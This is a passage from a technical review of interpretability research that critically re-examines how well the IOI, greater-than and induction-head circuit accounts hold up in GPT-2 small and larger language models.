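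Rai and colleagues also used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on the others. Each circuit had 5% of the model's edges, or about 1,600. Faithfulness again runs from 0 (the model on corrupted prompts) to 1 (the full model). They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit did worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts.

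The clearest failure to transfer was between names and letters. The name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.30, while circuits from two halves of the same variant had 0.58. Direct ablation of edges, which does not rely on gradients, also showed losses in both directions. GPT-2 small is almost perfect on both variants, and the same three-step algorithm describes its answers on both, but it seems to produce them through partly different connections.

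The results for name order complicate the idea that GPT-2 has two separate mechanisms. The circuit found on prompts where the right name comes first scored only 0.52 on prompts where it comes second, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85. But the second circuit scored 0.55 on prompts where the right name comes first, close to the first circuit's 0.59. The second circuit therefore seems to contain most of what the model needs for either order. This is compatible with Franco and colleagues' finding that head 9.9 receives different signals, since one set of edges can carry both.

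Some evidence also supports the claim that the heads stay the same when both names are repeated. The circuit found on ordinary prompts scored 0.61 on prompts with both names repeated, and the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.56. S2 hacking gives the ordinary circuit no advantage here, because its edges are not restricted to particular tokens and so also apply to the second "Mary".

Rai and colleagues tested circuits found by automatic search, so none of these scores measures the 26 heads from the original paper. The scores also depend on the search method. The IOI circuits found by simple EAP mostly scored below 0.3 even on the variant used to find them, and the researchers rightly disregard differences between circuits that score this low.

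#### Names and objects

Unlike the algorithm, GPT-2 small does not treat all names alike. A 2024 test ran the model on all of the roughly nine million sentences that can be made from the original lists of names, places and objects, using the templates that put the right name second. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 1.348% of them, or more than 120,000 sentences.

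The errors were concentrated on certain names. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient, the mean logit difference was 0.02, so the model had almost no preference between the two names on average. The mean was about 1.8 over most of Lisa's other recipients, but only 0.20 to 0.28 when the recipient was Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. These six names are all women's names, and the model may find them harder to tell apart, but the run did not test this. An average over random pairs of names, such as the 3.56 in the original paper, hides such cases.

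The object in the prompt can also affect whether the model succeeds. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. In four other random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was never below 75%.

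This is a large effect, but it is probably not a failure of the IOI circuit. The test counted an answer as right only if the model's first word was the correct name. After "gave the keys to", GPT-2 may well write "the", as in "the keys to the car", which would count as a failure even if "Mary" had a much higher logit than "John". The algorithm covers only the choice between names, not whether a name should come next.

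The same experiment warns against assuming that a labelled feature causes failures because it is active when they occur. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a sparse-autoencoder feature, labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, that was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and only 3 of the 239 successful ones. This suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was disrupting the task, but when they removed the feature from the prompts about keys, accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature detected the word but did not cause the failures, at least not on its own.

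### Which roles hold up

Most of the heads do roughly what they are named for, but the algorithm is too simple. The rule "drop the repeated name" predicts GPT-2 small's answer on nearly all prompts of the original kind. It does not predict that a repeat in a place name will have little effect, that two repeated names will be much harder to exclude than one, or that the model will have trouble with the names Lisa and Katie. A better description is that a repeated name becomes less likely by an amount that depends on its role in the sentence and on the other names present. Nobody has yet stated this as precisely as the three-step algorithm.

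| Class | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Confirmed | The same heads matter when both names are repeated, though the signals that reach 9.9 depend on name order |
| Negative name movers | Replaced by a broader role | 10.7 suppresses tokens that earlier layers are about to copy, in any kind of text; the evidence on 11.10 is thinner |
| Backup name movers | Sharpened | They attend to a name more when the name movers stop copying it; the trigger is unknown, and dropout is not needed |
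| S-inhibition | Sharpened | They select which repeated name to suppress; "position" may mean before or after "and" |
| Duplicate token | Confirmed, with a smaller part | They detect repeats even in place names, but detection alone does not get a name dropped |
| Induction | Mostly open | Some respond to either repeated name, but how they supply a position signal is still unexplained |
| Previous token | Mostly open | 4.11 treats both names alike; 2.2 favours the first, with an unclear effect on the answer |

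## What happened to the greater-than circuit?

The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the 2023 account, seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLPs 8 to 11 raise the logits of later years. Researchers have mostly returned to this circuit to test new methods, and they usually found the same parts. But the automated searches that matched the original result used the same contrast prompts as the original study, and few researchers have looked for cases where the circuit fails.

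### The 68 edges that ACDC kept

The most favourable result is from 2023, when Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, an algorithm that deletes edges that make little difference, on 100 of the original prompts. It kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit found by hand. They cover all five of its component types and include a path from MLP 0 through the middle-layer heads to the late MLPs. A random draw of 68 edges would include fewer than one from the circuit on average, so the overlap is strong evidence that these connections matter.

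ACDC's perfect precision is much weaker evidence that either circuit is complete, because a search that returned a single correct edge would also have perfect precision. Conmy and colleagues wrote out the hand-found circuit as 262 edges, and ACDC kept only 26% of them. A strict threshold makes perfect precision easier to achieve because it keeps only the edges with the largest effects.

The other 194 edges may be unnecessary, or ACDC may have dropped some of them because another route had the same effect. Shi and colleagues tested the same simplified circuit and found that about half of its edges could be removed. That would leave around 130 that matter, nearly twice as many as ACDC kept. ACDC took its replacement activations from the same kind of "01" prompts as the original researchers, so neither list would show a connection that those prompts hide.

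The result also depends on the threshold. ACDC found the 68 edges when it optimised the probability difference, the original paper's main score. Over all thresholds, its AUC with this score was only 0.461, compared with 0.853 for KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues calculated the AUC pessimistically, so 0.461 does not mean that ACDC did worse than guessing, but it does imply that any threshold that recovered 80% of the reference edges would also have kept at least 42% of all the others. ACDC picked out the strongest edges cleanly but could not distinguish the circuit's other edges from those outside it.

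The 262-edge circuit did fairly well. Its probability difference was 72%, against 84% for the full model on the same prompts, so it kept 86% of the model's difference. The original researchers' fuller version, which starts from the input tokens, had kept 88%. The KL divergence was 0.078, so on average the circuit gives a token about 92% of the probability the model gives it. The corresponding figure for the IOI circuit was 64%.

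The agreement between 86% and 88% is less impressive than it looks because both tests gave "01" input to the edges outside the circuit. The probability difference also hides a mismatch on the second score, which measures the cutoff at the start year. Hanna and colleagues found in 2023 that the circuit overshoots the full model on this score, with 8% for the main circuit and 10.5% for the fuller version, compared with 6.0% for the model. Something outside the circuit evidently blurs the boundary between wrong and right years.

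They also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits that shared no heads or no MLPs with theirs scored very low. Otherwise, the score rose with each shared component, and MLPs made the most difference. These circuits are a better control than a random set of edges, and their scores support the claim that the start year has to travel through these heads to these MLPs.

### Recovery with gradients

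The gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG also recover much of the circuit. In their 2024 comparison, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's small circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's, on a scale where 0 is the model on corrupted prompts and 1 is the model on clean ones. Circuits built from actual patching were not clearly better. EAP-IG also had higher precision and recall against the hand-found circuit, for both nodes and edges. Comparison with the hand-found circuit is more informative here than for IOI, because the greater-than circuit specifies its MLPs.

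Overlap with the hand-found circuit was still a poor predictor of faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found nodes had a faithfulness of 51%, compared with 0% for IOI. A circuit can therefore include nearly all of the hand-found nodes and miss half of the effect.

The same scale makes the original circuit look better. The full model's probability difference is about 81% on clean prompts and −46% on "01" prompts, so the main circuit's 72.7% becomes

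(72.7 + 46) / (81 + 46) ≈ 93%

In the reverse experiment, only the circuit received "01" input, and the score of −36.6% becomes about 7%. The rest of the model can therefore do very little of this task by itself, at least when the circuit is sending it the wrong year.

The 2024 comparison also supports the claim that the circuit generalises to related prompts. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for each of three tasks, which used the original prompt, a price range and a rising list of years. Any two of these circuits had a Jaccard index of at least 0.6 for nodes and about 0.4 for edges, and each circuit was highly faithful on the other two tasks. For most pairs of unrelated tasks, the circuit for one had almost no faithfulness on the other.

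In June 2026, Zhang and Wang reported that attribution patching recovers the heads of the greater-than circuit better with their second-order correction than without it. The exact list of edges is less settled, since greater-than was one of the tasks Wu and colleagues used to study how circuits vary between samples of prompts.

### Contrast years ending in "01" and "00"

All of these searches measured importance against a prompt whose start year ends in "01". Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, argued that this choice affects which heads seem specific to the task. Their method needs no patching. It starts at the final token's residual stream, works back through the network and keeps each edge whose importance exceeds a threshold. If vectors z₁, z₂ and so on add up to y, the importance of each depends on how close it is to the total:

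proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and importance is a vector's share of the total proximity. For example, if z₁ = (3, 1) and z₂ = (1, 1), then y = (4, 2). The proximities are 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, so z₁ has two thirds of the importance and z₂ has one third.

Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared in the resulting graphs. On the normal prompts, the heads from the 2023 circuit were among the most important, along with many others. The counts hardly changed when the start year ended in "01", so subtracting one set from the other left little that was specific to the task. When the start year ended in "00", the greater-than heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita took this as evidence that patching results are fragile, although they relied on attribution and did not repeat the path patching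 with "00".

The Mary-and-John sentence has no counterpart to this problem, so it helps to compare the year prompts directly:

| Start year | How GPT-2 receives it | Valid endings | What the contrast with 1732 removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1732 | "17" and "32" | 33 to 99 | – |
| 1701 | "17" and "01" | 02 to 99 | Which start year it is |
| 1700, in normal text | "1700" | 01 to 99 | Which start year it is, and the separate token for its last two digits |
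| 1700, split by force | "17" and "00" | 01 to 99 | Which start year it is, but with a token pair that normal text never contains |

Suppose a head copies the last two digits of the start year to the end of the sentence, "32" on the first prompt and "01" on the second. Patching inserts the "01" into the first run, which causes a large error, so it correctly identifies the head as important. With Ferrando and Voita's method, the head registers as active on both prompts, so the difference is close to zero. They write that their result contradicts the original paper, but patching measures whether the content of the head's output matters, while their method measures whether the head contributes on each prompt.

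Their count is also coarse, because it records only whether a head is in the graph. The 2023 paper found that one of the heads attends only weakly to the start year when that year ends in "01". A head could therefore contribute less on the "01" prompts and still count as active.

Ferrando and Voita explain the "01" result by noting that the model still has to rule out some years, such as "00". But the number of valid endings only goes from 98 to 99 between the two contrasts, which is too small a change to make greater-than necessary in one and unnecessary in the other. Tokenisation is a more likely cause. If "1700" is one token, the heads have no separate two-digit token to attend to. Forcing a split would give the model the kind of unnatural input that Hanna and colleagues excluded. A cleaner test would repeat the patching with an ordinary year such as 1768, which is still split into two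 tokens and changes the correct answers substantially.

*The Same But Different* (2024) studied multilingual models using both path patching and information flow routes, and notes that the latter tend to give larger circuits with more generic components. This is another reason not to treat every head active on both prompts as part of the greater-than mechanism.

The broader criticism is fair, though. A "01" prompt still requires a later year, so patching with it cannot find the parts of GPT-2 small that detect when a later year is needed. The circuit describes how the model uses the start year after that detection.

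The missing part matters because GPT-2 small is bad at recognising these situations. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found that the model also predicts larger numbers after "from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", where the number should be smaller. They also gave it unordered lists of random years. It mostly continued short lists with a number above the last one, and this preference gradually disappeared as the lists grew to 20 entries. The same circuit produced the behaviour. Predicting a larger number may therefore be closer to a default for numbers than a response to the meaning of the sentence.

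### Features in MLP 10

The 2023 paper left open whether the MLPs compare numbers or look up memorised answers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up this question for MLP 10. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP with many more internal units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers train it on the MLP's inputs and outputs to minimise

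‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. At a given token, an earlier feature contributes to a later one by

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

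The first factor depends on the prompt, but the second depends only on the weights, so researchers can use the second to look for connections that hold on any input, without a contrast prompt. They can also follow a feature through an attention head by including the head's OV matrix, though the method takes the attention pattern as given.

On a single greater-than prompt, the most important paths ran through features in MLP 10 that received their input through head 9.1. This broadly fits the original 2023 patching results, in which MLP 10 relied mostly on MLPs 8 and 9 and head 9.1 was linked to MLP 9. The direct route from head 9.1 to MLP 10 is a small addition.

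Dunefsky and colleagues then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the MLP 10 features whose activation varied most. These features were most strongly connected, through head 9.1, to early-layer features for two-digit numbers. This held even when the connections were computed from the weights alone, which surprised them because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

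Each of the three features that varied most is active for a range of start years, and it raises the scores of years after that range and lowers the scores of years before it. This suggests a simpler description than the one from 2023, which needed many neurons in combination. A few features could each cover part of the century, and their sum would favour later years. That is closer to a lookup table with wide, overlapping entries than to general arithmetic.

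To test the description, Dunefsky and colleagues zero-ablated all but the top *k* transcoder features and compared the result with keeping only the top *k* neurons of the original MLP. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score because it raises all years about equally. Leaving it out improved performance, but the transcoder never quite matched the original model.

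The comparison may be slightly biased against the neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both neurons and features by how much their activation varied, whereas the 2023 paper ranked neurons by the effect of patching them. The 24th feature shows that a unit's activation can vary a lot without the unit helping.

Wide ranges also don't explain the sharp cutoff. A feature that is active from 25 to 39 and raises every year from 40 would help with 1732, but it would have the same effect for 1726 and 1738 and would not raise the years 33 to 39. Other features or other MLPs would have to produce the sharp cutoff. Dunefsky and colleagues measured only the probability difference, which is not very sensitive to the cutoff's sharpness, and analysed only one of the four late MLPs. In the 2023 experiments, patching MLP 10's direct route to the logits reduced performance by 56%, but patching MLP 9's direct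 route reduced it by 28%, and patching its route through later MLPs reduced it by 32%.

### Simpler, or less tested?

The greater-than circuit seems to have drawn less dispute than IOI partly because it is simpler. Its heads move one piece of information, which the MLPs use. Much of the IOI dispute was about backup heads, negative heads and the meaning of a position signal, none of which has a known counterpart in the greater-than circuit. The original claims were also more modest, and Hanna and colleagues published the circuit's failures themselves, so later researchers had less to refute.

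The greater-than and IOI circuits both failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, and greater-than did worse than IOI on equivalence and minimality. These results would have supported a critical paper about greater-than as easily as one about IOI.

The greater-than circuit has therefore probably gone undisputed mainly because few people have tried to challenge it. The work on IOI includes causal scrubbing, tests on adversarial prompts and detailed studies of individual heads. For greater-than, the closest equivalents are two short case studies in papers about new methods. An obvious next test would be to remove head 9.1 or MLP 9 from both the circuit and the full model and check whether they fail in the same way. The greedy version of that test exposed the gaps in the IOI circuit.

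## Does the induction-head account hold in small and large models?

The induction-head account consists of two claims. The narrower one is that a previous-token head and an induction head together continue repeated text. The broader one is that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Researchers have tested the first mainly in a small model without MLPs and the second mainly in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and both have needed revision.

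### The mechanism in a two-layer model

In 2022 Redwood Research applied its causal scrubbing method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The method replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever a hypothesis allows it. The researchers picked heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads and 0.0 as the previous-token head, based on their attention patterns.

They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens where repetition tends to predict better than general word-pair statistics. They selected by the current token alone, so the test includes places where induction gives the wrong answer. The loss there was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads processed an unrelated text while the rest of the model processed the right one. The gap of 0.053 is what the heads contribute, and each hypothesis gets a score for how much of it remains:

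share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

The textbook hypothesis has one part for each input of an induction head. Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", the name has occurred once, and the text has now reached "Mrs Durs". The induction head at the second "urs" should attend to the first "ley":

- **Query:** it depends only on the embedding of the current token, "urs".
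- **Key:** it depends only on the previous-token head, which has recorded "urs" at the position of "ley". Redwood also tested whether this head really works by position. It took the head's attention weights from the unrelated text and kept only what the head reads from the directly preceding token.
- **Value:** it depends only on the embedding of "ley".

The three parts recovered 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately, but 35% when tested together. The researchers were not very surprised. They had asked some of the people behind the 2022 induction paper to guess the result from a description of the experiment, and the guesses were roughly right. The people who had proposed the account evidently did not think the textbook version was complete.

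Redwood then refined the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refinement 1 | All layer 0 heads, through their usual attention to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refinement 2 | The token two places back, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
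| Refinement 3 | Four layer 0 heads run normally, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Refinement 4 | Refinement 2, plus a specific claim about three of those heads, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Refinement 5 | Refinement 4, plus exceptions for the previous-token head, for keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement restores an effect that the textbook hypothesis mistakenly removes. Many layer 0 heads attend partly to the current token and so alter its representation predictably, and the induction heads have presumably learned to work with the altered version. The second refinement allows for matches on more than one token. In the example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier name, which may make an induction head respond more strongly.

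The third deals with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for instance, 0.2 attends to all previous occurrences of "Democratic". The copies have identical embeddings, so the head's output is much the same as if it attended only to the current token. But scrubbing damages that output, because it substitutes an attention pattern from another text, which points to the wrong places. Redwood therefore let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally. This gave the highest score, 91%, but left the hypothesis with hardly any claim about what the four heads do.

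The fourth refinement puts a claim back by splitting the output of each of the three heads:

output = (output if the head attended only to the current token) + remainder

The first term comes from the real text and the rest from the unrelated one. Redwood preferred this version, which scored 86%, to the one that scored 91%, because it specifies more of the mechanism and allows harsher interventions. The new claim lowered the score for queries only from 98% to 97%. Most of the loss came from the keys, where the previous-token head was again restricted to its usual pattern. The head departs from that pattern after "a" and "an", after certain quotation marks, and at "to" and full stops. The last refinement sorts positions into typical and atypical ones and takes attention only from a position of the same type. This recovered 89%, although the researchers called the two-way split clearly somewhat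 wrong.

In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook version, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The errors compound, so combining three approximations that each look passable can produce a poor account.

The basic sequence of marking, matching and copying survives these tests, but the claim that nothing else feeds the induction heads does not. The figures of 86% and 89% are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used scrubbing scores both to develop the hypotheses and to judge them. They also studied only two heads in one small model, and the share recovered was lower when they included all tokens.

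### The same pattern from a different mechanism

GPT-2 may contain induction heads that work in another way. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence in 2022 of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. Suppose "Mrs" occurs at position 40, "Dursley" at 41, and "Mrs" again much later:

1. At the second "Mrs", an earlier head attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position, 40.
2. The induction head turns this into a query for position 41.
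3. It attends to "Dursley" there and copies it.

The induction head attends to the same token as in the textbook account, but without using a previous-token head. This mechanism needs position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 adds this information to the stream, but the models in the 2022 induction paper and Redwood's two-layer model do not. Redwood's percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2.

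Studies of larger models rarely distinguish the two mechanisms, because most identify induction heads by their attention pattern on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues also required copying, but several later studies dropped this condition, which can change which heads count as induction heads. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, the head that follows a sentence across three languages scored 0.85 for attention and only 0.20 for copying.

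### Removing heads from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the kind of ablation that the 2022 paper lacked for large models. They tested Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads), ranking the heads by attention pattern and mean-ablating the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

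They measured few-shot accuracy, meaning how often the model answers a new question correctly after some solved examples in the prompt. In one task, the model labels a sequence of letters "Foo" if it alternates, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. In another, it labels pairs of words by category, such as a fruit with an animal. The examples never included the same pairing of categories in the same words as the question, so copying from an identical example would not work. Some of the results, in per cent of answers correct:

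| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, alternating letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, alternating letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
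| InternLM, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so removing about 31 heads left Llama almost unable to recognise the alternating pattern. The paper's text gives 18.3 points as Llama's largest drop on the two-label word pairs with ten examples. However, its table lists that figure under a different experiment and shows a larger drop for these word pairs, up to 32.2 points, when 3% of the heads were removed.

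Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tasks and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. Removing the top 1% of heads from Llama reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment classification, the benefit fell by 113%, meaning the examples made the model worse. But on hate speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing top-ranked and random heads from Llama, and on one task in InternLM, removing a random 3% of heads did more harm than removing the top 3%.

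The 18.3 points come from an experiment called attention knockout. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that followed an earlier token of the same kind. In Llama this usually did somewhat less damage than removing the heads, and in InternLM it mostly did more. They conclude that the heads depend on the induction pattern. The experiment is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a mechanism in a large model, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. On the letter tasks, the block applied to labels, line breaks and colons, so it would impair any head that reads the labels, whatever the head does with them afterwards.

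### Function vector heads

One such alternative is the function vector head, whose output summarizes the task. For a prompt containing "hot: cold", "tall: short" and then "big:", the summary would be something like "give the opposite". Researchers can extract this summary as a vector and add it to the model's activations on another prompt. The model then often performs the task even if that prompt has no useful examples.

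Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. For induction, they used only the attention pattern on repeated random tokens. To score a head as a function vector head, they took three steps:

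1. Average the head's output over normal prompts for a task, each with ten solved examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Insert the average into the run on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the score of the right answer rises.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score shared no heads with the top 2% by function vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. The typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranks about as high on function vector score.

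That correlation can make an ablation study misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-ranked induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, much as in the 2024 study. They then repeated the test but kept every head ranked in the top 2% for function vectors. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top 2% for induction still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between the two effects widened with model size, and the two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

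The accuracies are averages over 19 tasks, with 100 prompts each, that the researchers kept separate from the 26 they used to find the function vector heads. The results also held when they ablated heads with zeros or with the outputs of other heads instead of with means. This is good evidence that heads with a high induction score and a low function vector score contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models.

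The comparison is still biased toward function vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on correct answers in few-shot tasks but select induction heads for where they attend in random text. Function vector heads are therefore likely to do better on more few-shot tasks. A fairer comparison would also select induction heads by a causal effect, such as their effect on copying.

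Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads, so the heads they removed may have included some. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. In their experiments the answer is always a label that already occurs in the prompt, so a head can supply it by copying. Many tasks in the other study require a new word, such as a translation, which copying alone cannot provide. Neither paper tested whether this explains the disagreement, and they studied no model in common.

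### Loss late in the text and few-shot accuracy

Both studies measure something other than what the 2022 claim was about. Olsson and colleagues knew that in-context learning often means performing a task from examples, but they scored it by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens because that measure is more general and does not depend on the choice of tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt also measured this loss difference, on 10,000 documents. In GPT-2 medium and larger models, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank with model size. On the other measure, removing function vector heads had the larger effect. In the smallest models, removing either group did not affect the loss difference noticeably more than removing random heads. This appears to conflict with the 2022 ablations, in which induction heads clearly contributed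 in small models with MLPs, but the two studies used different models and chose heads differently.

A difference between two losses can also hide damage. Some invented numbers show how:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Without heads A | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Without heads B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Removing A makes the model worse at both positions, and does more harm than removing B even at token 500. The difference between the two positions shows only the damage from removing B, because the damage from removing A cancels out.

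Something similar happens in a real model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 9% of the heads of either kind from 36-layer models and measured the loss at every position up to token 4,096. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads early in the text. That harm then largely levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing function vector heads still did more harm late in the text. But removing induction heads reduced the 2022 score more, so anyone relying on that score would have wrongly concluded that induction heads had the larger effect on late predictions.

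Kapl and colleagues mainly wanted to compare this ordinary model with two others that reuse computation across layers. They started training the "grown" model with four layers and repeatedly duplicated the middle four until it had 36. The copies could then diverge. The "looped" model has 28 distinct layers and runs eight of them twice. They trained all three models on the same text.

In the grown and looped models, induction heads came to matter more than function vector heads as the text went on. Removing larger shares of the induction heads also reduced both few-shot performance and the loss difference more than in the ordinary model. Function vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models. Which kind of head matters more therefore depends on the position in the text, how the model got its layers, and the measure used. A 9% ablation also removes many heads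 that only weakly fit either kind, since this study, like the 2025 one, treats the top 2% as the clear cases. Each model had a single training run, so some differences between them may be due to chance.

The looped model also shows that the loss difference can mislead. It predicted both early and late tokens worse than the ordinary model did, but its loss fell more between them, which would count as better in-context learning under the 2022 definition. The drop was larger partly because its loss on early tokens was higher.

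The 2022 claim has some support on its original measure, the loss difference, in models with up to several billion parameters. Induction heads affect the loss difference more than the competing heads do, but this is far from showing that they account for most of it. The claim does not hold in the larger models for few-shot learning, which is what people usually mean by in-context learning.

### Do induction heads help during training?

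Ablating heads in a fully trained model can miss a role they had earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No heads changed from function vector heads to induction heads. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, well before the function vector heads appeared.

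The researchers conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that the changing heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction score falls as their attention becomes more varied. They think this fits less well, because function vector heads with low induction scores are important too. But the first conjecture does not explain how such heads came about either, if they never showed induction.

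The timing fits a caveat in the 2022 paper. Olsson and colleagues considered the case for induction heads stronger when in-context learning first jumps than at the end of training, because the mechanism behind their score could change after the jump.

Kapl and colleagues traced the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads back to four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from two of them, which already had high scores before the first duplication. This tracing doesn't show whether the model needs its induction heads. The looped model ended training with induction scores close to those of the ordinary model, yet it depended more on its induction heads.

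Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to increase induction activity directly. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on normal text mixed with artificial snippets, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the normal examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed both directions. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so those given snippets saw less natural text.

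The snippets did not reliably improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best version with snippets averaged 22.5, 23.9 and 24.3 at the three sizes, against 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2 for natural text alone. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but natural text alone was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

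Sabry and Belz conclude that more induction activity does not produce more in-context learning. Their two smaller model sizes support this, since the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly larger numbers without consistently improving accuracy. The results at the largest size do not support it. The model trained on natural text had earlier and stronger induction peaks, with 12 heads showing some induction compared with six in the best snippet model, and it did better on the simple tasks, as the induction account would predict. The snippets also made models of every size worse at predicting ordinary text, so training on less natural text may explain some of the results.

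They also removed the top induction heads from each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Repeated snippets: induction heads removed | Repeated snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
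| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets create redundant heads that can replace one another. This is plausible, but the smallest model's results are noisy, since removing random heads produced a gain of 17%. Sabry and Belz also did not exclude function vector heads, although the simple tasks come from the collection researchers use to identify those heads. Some of the damage could therefore have come from removing function vector heads with high induction scores.

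Yin and Steinhardt proposed a more direct test of the stepping-stone idea, which would suppress induction heads during training and check whether function vector heads still form. If function vector heads formed as usual, that would suggest induction appears early in training but is not a precondition for few-shot learning.

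## Do the IOI and greater-than circuits recur in larger models?

Researchers worked out the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. How far the accounts apply to other language models depends on what recurs there, and recurrence comes in three grades:

- **Same behaviour:** the other model also answers "Mary", or a year above 32.
- **Same algorithm:** it also finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other, but different kinds of head may carry out the steps.
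- **Same arrangement:** it has the same kinds of head, connected in the same order, so that S-inhibition heads steer name movers, for example.

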